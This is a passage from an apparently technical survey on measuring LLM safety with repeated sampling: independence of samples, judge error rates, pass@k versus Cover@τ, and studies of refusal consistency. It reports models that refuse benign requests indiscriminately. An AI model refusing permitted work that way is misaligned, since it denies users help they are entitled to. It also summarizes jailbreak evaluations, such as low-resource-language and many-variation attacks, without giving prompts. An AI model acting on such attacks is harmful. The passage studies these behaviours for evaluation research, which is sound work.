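Every formula so far assumes that the n answers are independent draws. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that some of the answers they sampled were not. To study attackers who submit a request up to 100 times, they drew 100 answers for each of 100 harmful behaviours. In one arm of the experiment, a fixed template produced the same prompt every time, and the target model ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The 100 answers for each behaviour were in effect one repeated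 attempt, differing only through small irregularities in how the software processed requests in batches.

Nobody could have seen this by reading the answers, since each was a genuine response from the model. The estimator's output didn't reveal it either. The estimator correctly computes the share of groups of recorded answers that contain a success, however the answers were produced, but that share predicts an attacker's chance of success in N attempts only if the answers came from independent attempts. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 and reran all the experiments.

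Copies also weaken the limits on p. If a cache returned one sampled answer 1,000 times, the evaluator would have a single observation. If that answer were unsafe, it would rule out only values of p above 95%, whereas 1,000 independent unsafe answers would rule out values above 0.3%.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each prompt by the number of draws. After the repair, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. They treat a low ratio as a warning rather than proof of an error, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same stock refusal every time. A model that always declines in the same words would also score low, even if sampling were working properly.

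A high number of distinct outputs does not prove that the samples are independent. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature zero and got between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment. All were correct and differed only in details such as variable names, comments and code arrangement. A check for exact copies would count these as separate attempts, although together they contain little more information about success than one program does.

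In tests of agents, the variation between runs may come from outside the model under test. Aleksandrov and colleagues used deterministic settings for their agents and relied on a second model, which played the user at temperature 0, 0.5 or 1.0, to make the runs differ. At 0, both models were nominally deterministic, so five runs may have been equivalent to fewer than five independent trials.

Even properly sampled answers are not independent evidence about how a model treats harmful requests in general, because answers to the same prompt share the same p. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean success rate was 0.48. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, while accounting for which task each result came from gave 0.073, nearly three times as much. Sampling more answers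 per prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, but only testing more prompts can reduce the uncertainty about untested ones.

### How judge errors accumulate

Suppose a model never answers a prompt safely, but the judge wrongly marks 5% of its answers as safe. If the mistakes are independent, the prompt passes any-of-20 with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An evaluator would find at least one "safe" answer for nearly two thirds of such prompts and might conclude that the model has safety knowledge it rarely uses.

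Judge errors have the reverse effect on all-of-N safe. If a model always answers safely and the judge wrongly marks 5% of its answers as harmful, the model passes all-of-20 only 36% of the time. Majority vote is much less sensitive to judge errors. If a 10-10 tie counts as safe, the never-safe model passes a majority vote of 20 only when the judge makes at least 10 mistakes on the same prompt, which has a probability of about one in a hundred million. If a tie does not count as safe, the judge must make at least 11 mistakes, and the probability falls to about one in two billion.

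More generally, let s be the share of safe answers that the judge marks safe, and f the share of unsafe answers that it marks safe. The rate of answers marked safe is then

sp + f(1 − p).

Drawing more answers makes the estimate of this rate more precise but does not bring the rate closer to p. An evaluator who knows s and f can correct the observed rate by subtracting f and dividing by s − f. If the judge marks 3 of 20 answers safe, with f = 0.05 and s = 1, the correction lowers the estimate of p from 0.15 to about 0.11. With f = 0.15 it lowers the estimate to zero, because all three could be harmful answers that the judge passed by mistake.

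Many evaluations report overall agreement with human labels, but f cannot be determined from this figure because it combines mistakes in both directions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) therefore reports the false positive rate separately. It counts a successful attack as a positive, so each false positive adds directly to the measured attack success. For any-of-N safe, the harmful mistake is the opposite one, when the judge misses a successful attack.

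Error rates also depend on the kind of text the judge reads. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that four open models had given under attack and that an automatic judge had marked harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts are swapped.) Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, did little better than guessing. They would do better on a full set of answers, because the first judge had already removed the plain refusals, but whether an attack counts as successful depends on the hard cases that remain.

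One of the attacks in that study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge thousands of opportunities to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before a correction for false positives and the lowest afterward. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful, which is probably too severe for requests with many flagged answers. If each flagged answer independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful.

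Independence is a strong assumption for judge errors too. If a 5% error rate came entirely from one prompt in twenty, on which the judge was always wrong, only 5% of never-safe prompts would wrongly pass any-of-20, compared with 64% when the errors are independent. Majority vote would not help, because the judge would be wrong about every answer to those prompts. Real judges do make systematic errors like this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that puts requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful on all 50 requests to one model. The researchers read the 50 final answers and found that in 31 of them the model had merely translated the request back into English.

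Repeating the judge call reduces only random errors. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that a judge running above temperature zero can give different verdicts on the same answer, so it counts an attack as successful only if several calls all agree that it was. If an answer likewise counted as safe only when three calls agreed, and each call had an independent 5% error rate, the false any-of-20 rate would fall from 64% to about 0.25%, though more answers that really are safe would be rejected. A judge that consistently misreads a certain kind of text can make the same error on every call, so the paper's conclusion that an answer which passes every call is genuinely harmful does not always hold. Using several different judges may not solve the problem either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found harmful behaviours on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

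### Fifty requests, a hundred answers each

Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much the choice of judge matters when there are many answers. They gave Llama 2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and repeated each one 100 times without changing the wording. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They counted an attack as successful if the judge rated at least one answer to the request harmful.

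Three judges evaluated the answers. The first looks for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as harmful. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scores whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. One of the researchers also read through answers informally. The single-answer column comes from the main benchmark in the same study.

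| Judge | Attack success, 1 answer per request | Attack success, 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading | not reported | about 42% |

The three judges agree completely and the model looks safe when each request gets one answer. With 100 answers per request, the all-of-100 safe score is 0%, 20% or 50%, depending on the judge.

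The 100% figure means only that every request drew at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. Some of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues inspected were incoherent text containing words from the request. A small share of such answers could produce the result. If 5% of answers were harmless but lacked a refusal phrase, each request would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts.

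The 50% figure is more credible, but small error rates could also inflate it. If the Qwen3 judge read all 100 answers and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, independently, the measured attack success would be about 50% even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Nobody had measured the judge's error rate on this task. The informal reading largely agreed with the judge on the requests the judge counted as successes, so errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. But the reader had no written criteria, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the 42% as an informal observation.

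The paper also does not make clear whether the Qwen3 judge read every answer or only a candidate that another scoring model had selected. The main benchmark's settings include a fixed random seed, which would normally make repeated answers identical, and the paper says the other settings stayed the same. The rise from no successes to 50 under the phrase search shows that the answers did vary, but the paper does not report how many were distinct.

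The researchers ran the experiment once, on one small model and 50 requests, and claim no statistical significance for any of the differences. Even with a perfect judge, 25 successes in 50 requests would be compatible with a success rate of roughly 36 to 64% among similar requests.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less probable without ruling them out, but they leave open whether the extra successes are an artefact of sampling. Readers cannot tell from the published figures, which show only whether each request had at least one success in 100 attempts. A request that drew one harmful answer counts the same as one that drew 60. If the number of harmful answers to each request were available, readers could apply the unbiased estimators for any N up to 100. They could also see whether the harmful answers were isolated, as occasional judge errors would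 produce, or made up a substantial share of the answers to a request.

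## Why one safe answer in N may be chance

Even with independent samples and a perfect judge, a model may pass any-of-N safe by luck, because it can easily produce a refusal without knowing anything about the request. Researchers who test models on mathematics and programming often take one success in many attempts as a sign of ability, which is reasonable when the answers are hard to guess.

### The case for pass@k as a measure of ability

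The argument comes from a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use those it already has. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, and counted a problem as within a model's potential if any of k attempts solved it. They did not use majority voting because it can miss a correct solution that the model rarely produces.

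The trained models did better at small k, but the untrained "base" models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rare success should count because training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes samples it. Pass@k therefore indicates which problems further training could improve. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) similarly uses pass@8 to test whether the model's output distribution contains any correct line of reasoning.

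*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can have an ability even when its success rate is low. The base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test, on a single attempt. When the researchers fixed the first two tokens of each answer as a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay", it solved 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. The two tokens contain no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve the extra problems.

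In principle, training can reinforce whatever a model samples, but in practice it draws only a few attempts per problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that a correct solution with probability 0.01 is missing from 92% of groups of eight attempts. A group with no correct solution gives training no direct signal about that problem.

A model that fails at large k may still succeed after further training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems that a model solved only after many attempts or not at all in 256, and showed the model a teacher model's worked solutions before reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

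Pass@k can also fall even when a model has lost no ability. Suppose a model has two methods and picks each half the time. Only the first solves 70% of the problems, and only the second solves the remaining 30%. Pass@1 is 0.50 and pass@10 is 0.999. If training makes the model pick the first method 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 0.66 and pass@10 falls to about 0.90, although the model can still carry out both methods. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves more generally that if each method is the only one that solves some of the problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can do, but the proof assumes a fixed set of methods, so it doesn't cover a model that learns a new one.

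In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models do learn to solve new problems. Some problems that their base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. A larger number stopped being solvable, so the average pass@k fell and hid the gains. Pass@k is therefore an imperfect measure of ability even in mathematics, but a success there is usually informative, because most wrong methods do not give the right answer.

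### Guessing and Cover@τ

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues object in *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) that pass@k rewards guessing when k is large, because it approaches 1 as k grows if each attempt has any chance of being correct. One of their test sets, made up of probability problems, had only 30 different correct answers. The base model solved every problem in it when given 8,192 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that rare correct answers may be luck. They relied partly on programming problems, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. In mathematics, they read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning. On a harder test, the same was true of 5 out of 6 problems.

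Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, viewed pass@k less favourably. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every K up to 1,024, which suggests that much of the base model's apparent strength came from lucky answers. It is still unclear how common guessing was, because Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for only about 30 problems, and Wen and colleagues used another language model as the judge, whose mistakes would accumulate over 1,024 attempts.

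Dragoi and colleagues propose a different metric, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ (the Greek letter tau). If there are T problems and p_i is the success probability on problem i, then

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p_i ≥ τ) / T.

In practice, an evaluator substitutes c/n for each p_i. Raising τ narrows the count from problems the model solves at least occasionally to those it solves reliably.

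One model guesses at random among 30 possible answers, so its chance p of being right is 1/30 on every problem. Another model solves 40% of the problems nine times in ten and never solves the others.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among 30 answers | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Solves 40% of problems reliably | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Pass@100 ranks the guesser far above the model that can solve some of the problems. Cover@τ ranks them correctly at both thresholds.

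Dragoi and colleagues also show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 100, thresholds below 0.05 have 99.4% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds. When all N answers must be safe, the same derivation gives the weight Nτ^(N − 1), so at N = 100, thresholds above 0.95 have 99.4% of the weight. Majority vote approaches Cover@0.5 as the number of votes grows.

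The choice of threshold made a large difference on five mathematics tasks that differed from the models' training problems. The base model solved 14.9% of the problems at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. The best trained model solved 33.6% at τ = 0.2 and 23.3% at τ = 0.8.

Cover@τ measures reliability, so it removes rare successes that come from knowledge along with rare lucky guesses. At τ = 0.2, a model that recognizes every harmful request but refuses only 15% of the time scores zero, while a model that refuses any request at random 30% of the time scores 100%.

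### The indiscriminate refuser

A mathematics problem may have thousands of plausible answers, but a safety evaluation usually reduces each answer to safe or unsafe, which makes guessing easier. Some evaluators already account for guessing. *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed all multiple-choice questions from a pass@k test so that the model could not find the right option by repeated guessing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates how easily an agent could guess a benchmark's answers, and treats a 10% success rate from uninformed guessing as a moderate problem. A model that guesses can pass an any-of-N safe test far more often than that.

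Consider a model that refuses 30% of all requests at random. With ten answers per request, it passes any-of-10 safe on 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, of harmful requests. It also refuses 97% of benign controls at least once. Compare it with the model from an earlier example, which refuses harmful requests 15% of the time and benign controls 1% of the time:

| Model | Harmful requests refused at least once in 10 | Benign controls refused at least once in 10 |
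|---|---|---|
| Refuses 30% of everything | 97% | 97% |
| Refuses 15% of harmful requests and 1% of controls | 80% | 10% |

The model that cannot tell the requests apart gets the higher safety score. The controls reveal the difference at once.

Training can produce a model much like the indiscriminate refuser. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. In the strongest version, unsafe answers on three broader sets of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts, which only look dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. Judged only on the harmful requests, this model would seem to have excellent safety knowledge.

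This result also weakens the argument from reinforcement when researchers apply it to safety. Training can make a model's occasional refusals more frequent, but the extra refusals need not depend on whether the request is harmful. If the training contains only harmful requests, the model can earn rewards by repeating the same refusal every time. Repeating one sentence would not work in mathematics, because the checker rejects any answer that is wrong for the particular problem.

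### Stock refusals

Many refusals consist largely of repeated text. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions and counted how often each five-word opening appeared in the answers. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of the answers to ordinary instructions and more than 20% of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

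The researchers then trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed unrelated sentence, or a safe response written for each prompt. The model learned to reproduce both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even for harmful prompts it had not seen. When trained on the responses written for each prompt, it did not settle on a single text. A model can therefore learn a refusal much as it learns any other string.

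A model may still recognize harm when it gives a stock refusal. The common openings were rare after ordinary instructions, so something about the harmful instructions triggered them. But the trigger could be a dangerous-looking word, since the ordinary instructions were not chosen to resemble the harmful ones. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues compared small, older models' answers to different requests, so their figures do not measure how similar 20 answers to the same request would be. Still, if half the refusals of 1,000 different requests share an opening, repeated refusals of one request probably differ little.

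The opening words can also determine whether the answer is a refusal. When Wang and colleagues made Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with "I'm sorry", it tended to refuse harmful and benign requests alike. Sampling may occasionally produce such an opening by chance, and the model may then refuse because an apology usually leads to a refusal. The opening that improved the model's mathematics made its refusals more selective, which suggests that the model had some information about harm. An evaluator who counted only refusals of harmful requests could not distinguish indiscriminate refusal from selective refusal.

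### How much one safe answer shows

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. An evaluator multiplies their earlier odds for the first explanation against the second by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose a model with safety knowledge answers a harmful request safely with probability 0.6, and a model without it does so with probability 0.1. If an evaluator draws one answer and it is safe, the likelihood ratio is 6 to 1 in favour of knowledge. An evaluator who initially thought the model was equally likely to have or lack the knowledge should now be 86% confident that it has it.

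With any-of-N safe, the observation is that at least one of N answers was safe, and the ratio is

(1 − 0.4^N) / (1 − 0.9^N).

For N = 5, the ratio is 0.990/0.410, or about 2.4 to 1. For N = 20, it is about 1.1 to 1, which would raise the evaluator's confidence from 50% to only 53%. A pass becomes weaker evidence as N grows because extra attempts make the ignorant model more likely to pass, while the knowing model was already likely to pass.

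Failing to produce any safe answer is stronger evidence of ignorance when N is larger. If none of five answers is safe, the evidence favours ignorance by 58 to 1. But if one safe answer in 20 counts as a pass, the ignorant model fails only 12% of the time, so an evaluator will usually see a pass and learn almost nothing from it.

Keeping the full count avoids this loss. If c of n independent answers are safe, the likelihood ratio is

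(0.6/0.1)^c × (0.4/0.9)^(n − c).

Each safe answer multiplies the odds by 6, and each unsafe answer multiplies them by about 0.44. The results for five answers are:

| Safe answers in 5 | Evidence from any-of-5 | Evidence from the full count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 to 1 for ignorance | 58 to 1 for ignorance |
| 1 | 2.4 to 1 for knowledge | 4.3 to 1 for ignorance |
| 2 | 2.4 to 1 for knowledge | 3.2 to 1 for knowledge |
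| 3 | 2.4 to 1 for knowledge | 43 to 1 for knowledge |
| 4 | 2.4 to 1 for knowledge | 576 to 1 for knowledge |
| 5 | 2.4 to 1 for knowledge | 7,776 to 1 for knowledge |

When exactly one answer in five is safe, any-of-5 records a pass, but the result is evidence of ignorance because an ignorant model is over four times as likely as a knowledgeable one to produce it. With 20 answers, the count favours knowledge only if at least seven are safe. The 3 refusals in 20 from Larsen's study would favour ignorance by about 4,500 to 1, even though the request passes the any-of-20 test.

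That last figure depends on the assumption that a model with safety knowledge usually acts on it. A model that has the knowledge but seldom uses it might have p = 0.15. If an ignorant model had p = 0.1, 3 safe answers in 20 would favour knowledge by only 1.3 to 1. If the ignorant model also had p = 0.15, the ratio would be 1 no matter how many answers the evaluator drew or how many of them were safe.

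A specific answer that is hard to guess is much better evidence of knowledge. Suppose a model that knows a fact states it in 5% of its answers, while a model that doesn't know it guesses it correctly once in 10,000. A single correct answer then favours knowledge by 500 to 1. If the evaluator draws 20 answers and records only that at least one was correct, the ratio is still about 320 to 1, but with 10,000 answers it falls to 1.6 to 1. One success in many attempts is convincing only if guessing would rarely succeed in that many attempts. This is usually true of programs that pass thorough tests but not of refusals.

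### Benign controls

The most direct fix is to sample benign controls as often as the harmful requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) used 500 ordinary harmless queries from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. These can expose a model that refuses everything, but not necessarily one that reacts to alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a more demanding example, "How to kill a python process", which is similar to the earlier question about a frozen computer program.

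López-Ávila and colleagues built 1,539 pairs of political requests, each with a harmful one to refuse and a benign one on the same subject to answer. One version of their model refused 91.9% of the harmful requests and 32.9% of the benign ones, so it was 2.8 times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a benign one. After training on similar pairs, it refused 87.7% and 4.2%, a ratio of 21. Each refusal was then far better evidence that the model was responding to harm, even though it refused slightly fewer harmful requests.

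Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to respond. Let H be the refusal rate for harmful requests and F the refusal rate for harmless ones. If z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, then

discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

(Here c stands for the criterion, not the count of safe answers.) A higher d′ means that the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from controls, and a higher criterion means that the model is more reluctant to refuse. The model that refuses 30% of everything has a d′ of 0 and a criterion of 0.52. The model that refuses 15% of harmful requests and 1% of controls has a d′ of 1.29 and a criterion of 1.68. It distinguishes the requests but seldom refuses, as we would expect from a model with unused safety knowledge.

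*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this method to 13 models. It kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Prompts that emphasized refusal lowered the criterion in all 13 models compared with prompts that emphasized answering. Effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. Changing the system prompt can therefore raise an any-of-N score considerably without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence is weaker for the three leading proprietary models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests per condition.

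Two generations of a model can differ in the same way. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents decline tasks they should not carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, but the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. By the formulas above, the older model would decline about 56% of the tasks it should decline, and the newer one about 46%. An evaluator who looked only at those tasks might think the newer model knew less.

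Even with controls, refusal rates don't capture knowledge that a model shows in other ways, such as warnings. Gupta and Tanwisuth count every non-refusal, including clarifying questions and offers of safe help, as a failure to detect harm.

### Specific reasons and a chance baseline

An evaluator can also use a stricter test that a model is less likely to pass by luck. CoT-Pass@K does this in mathematics by requiring correct reasoning. The equivalent for safety is to count a refusal only if it gives the right reason for refusing that particular request. "I can't help with that" could follow any request, but a model is unlikely to write "Bleach and acid together release chlorine gas" by chance, because that reason applies to very few requests.

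If a model gives a correct reason for refusing, it has information about the harm, even if that reason did not cause the refusal. The model may have begun with a stock apology and worked out the reason afterwards. The evaluator should check the responses to harmless control requests for invented reasons, because a model that refuses everything may also claim that those requests are dangerous. A refusal without a reason proves little, since developers may have trained the model to refuse briefly.

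Evaluators should report the score that chance alone would produce. On a test with m possible answers, a random guesser is right with probability 1/m and would pass any-of-N with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)^N. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) recommends a higher baseline when researchers try several prompts and report the best result, because the best of several random guessers scores above 1/m. Evaluators who try several system prompts or temperatures and keep the highest any-of-N score should make the same correction.

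For refusals, the model's refusal rate on benign controls is a better estimate of chance than one half, because a model without safety knowledge does not refuse and help with equal probability. If it refuses each control with probability 0.02 in each answer, it will refuse 33% of them at least once in 20 answers, so an any-of-20 score of 35% on harmful requests would be almost no evidence of knowledge. If the same 2% came from a few controls that the model always refuses, the baseline would stay at 2%. One answer per control can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to draw 20 answers to each control as well.

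## What repeated sampling of refusals and majority votes has found

Researchers who sample several answers to each harmful request usually publish averages without the count for each request. Jiang and colleagues ran one of the earliest such studies in February 2025, testing 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Newer models have since replaced all 12, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but they illustrate how much information is lost in an average.

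### One average, very different prompts

The researchers drew five answers to each of 60 plainly harmful requests from StrongReject, a standard benchmark. If every prompt had the same probability p of a safe answer, the all-of-5 score would be close to the mean share of safe answers raised to the fifth power. The last column gives that prediction for six of the models.

| Model | Mean share of safe answers | Majority vote | All-of-5 safe | All-of-5 if all prompts shared one p |
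|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 24.7% | 20.0% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| R1-8B | 47.7% | 48.3% | 18.3% | 2.5% |
| R1-70B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| Kimi-k1.5 | 72.7% | 76.7% | 41.7% | 20.3% |
| R1 | 93.7% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| QwQ | 97.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 85.9% |

R1-8B is a small open model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its full-sized R1. It answered safely 47.7% of the time. If every prompt had the same probability p of a safe answer, only one or two of the 60 should have drawn five safe answers, but 11 did. Under that assumption, a count that high would occur less than once in a million experiments, so the prompts must differ greatly in p. The gap between the expected and observed counts is small for the full R1, because it answers safely 94% of the time, which leaves little room for prompts to differ.

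Some of the spread may come from systematic errors by the judge, Llama-Guard. The results also depend on which parts of a response are judged. Jiang and colleagues assessed the reasoning and the final answer together. When they judged the two separately, 22.4% of the R1 models' responses to StrongReject had unsafe reasoning but a safe final answer. An evaluator who read only the final answers would therefore have counted many more responses as safe.

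The published figures leave out any-of-5 safe, and readers cannot work it out from the other three metrics. R1-8B gave 300 answers, of which 143 were safe. Eleven prompts account for 55 of these. Another 18 prompts passed the majority vote with three or four safe answers each, which leaves 31 prompts with two or fewer. Those 31 prompts share between 16 and 34 safe answers, depending on how many of the 18 had three and how many had four. The number of prompts with at least one safe answer could therefore lie anywhere between these extremes:

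| Safe answers in 5 | Prompts, if any-of-5 is as low as possible | Prompts, if any-of-5 is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 31 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 18 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Any-of-5 safe | 62% | 100% |

Both columns produce the exact scores that Jiang and colleagues report. In one, the model never answered 23 of the requests safely, as we would expect if it lacked the relevant knowledge. In the other, it answered every request safely at least once. For WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past a model's training, the same calculation puts the share of prompts with at least one safe answer between 60 and 86%, so at least 7 of the 50 prompts drew no safe answer from R1-8B. The evaluators already had the count for each prompt, and publishing those counts would have shown how many requests never drew a safe answer, with little extra work.

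Larger samples show how much requests can differ in how often they draw harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 StrongReject requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For each of the other 26%, the chance of a harmful answer is probably below 0.03%. At the other extreme, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer even under greedy decoding. The 74% figure is less certain than the wide variation between requests, because a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe.

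### Requests on which the answer changes

In Larsen's study of 876 harmful requests (December 2025, revised October 2026), each model answered every request 20 times, and each answer was labelled as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 labels were not all the same on 18 to 28% of requests.

Many of the changes were between refusing and partially helping. Averaged over the models, the label changed on 24.9% of requests. That figure falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as harmful, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. These rates include any request with even one differing answer, so a 19-1 split counts the same as a 10-10 split. Under a stricter test, 6.7 to 12.0% of requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label.

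The share of requests that were unstable varied widely by subject. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, such as those for a passage from a protected book, were unstable. The rate was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for the 15 requests about self-harm. The exact figures are uncertain. Unless the categories overlap, they imply about 132 unstable requests, which is more than the 125 implied by the highest rate the study gives for any one model, 14.3%. The category figures may combine several models.

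Larsen suggests that the models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. People disagree about this too, since quoting a few lines of a song is often acceptable but copying out a whole novel is not. If the training examples were inconsistent, a model that refuses half the time may have learned that inconsistency accurately and have no unused knowledge. A model with unused knowledge would produce the same counts. It might recognize that a text is protected and that it should decline, but its tendency to help usually prevails. It is also possible that a small model doesn't remember the text. It may then offer a summary or an invented passage, which a judge could label as partial help.

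An evaluator could add benign controls by pairing each request for a protected passage with a request for an equally famous passage whose copyright has expired. If the model refuses the protected one more often, copyright status affects its answers. If it refuses both equally often, it is probably reacting to the form of the request. The evaluator could also ask people to label the same requests, to separate unclear norms from unused knowledge. Where people agree but the model's answers still vary across samples, an unclear norm is a weaker explanation.

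Some of the consistency of refusals on plainly harmful subjects may come from a reaction to vocabulary. Larsen found that requests containing words such as "bomb" or "hack" were slightly more stable than others. Larsen also trained a classifier on surface features alone, such as word length and the number of alarming words. Given one stable and one unstable request, it would pick out the unstable one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

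### Changes at temperature zero

Larsen's revision also examines why labels still changed between greedy runs. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also inconsistent, probably in part because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0. When all five texts for a request were identical, any change of label must have come from the judge. The label changed for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama and for 9 of 154 (5.8%) with Qwen. If the Qwen rate held for all 876 requests, the judge would account for about 51 of the 81 label changes that Larsen found for Qwen at temperature zero. This is a rough extrapolation, because requests that produce identical texts may be easier or harder to judge than the others.

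Larsen also compared this judge with another, Llama 3.1 70B, on two of the models. When he kept only the answers that both judges agreed on, the share of requests whose label changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge noise does not explain the whole drop, because this filter also removes borderline answers where the model's behavior really did vary.

### Higher temperatures and lost refusals

Raising the temperature makes labels change more often between runs. At temperature 1.0, labels changed between Larsen's five runs on 12 to 24% of requests. The average failure rate changes much less. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) repeated prompts 100 times at each temperature and found failure rates of 5.5% at zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater reports 100 unique samples for every prompt even at temperature zero,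 but Larsen found many identical texts under greedy decoding, so that figure may count recorded runs rather than distinct answers.

The all-of-N safe score is especially sensitive to temperature. At temperature zero, five answers to a prompt are nearly identical, so the all-of-5 score is almost the same as the single-answer score. As the temperature rises, the answers vary more, and all-of-5 can fall even if the mean share of safe answers stays the same. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, R1-7B's all-of-5 score fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Greater variety alone would probably cause part of that fall.

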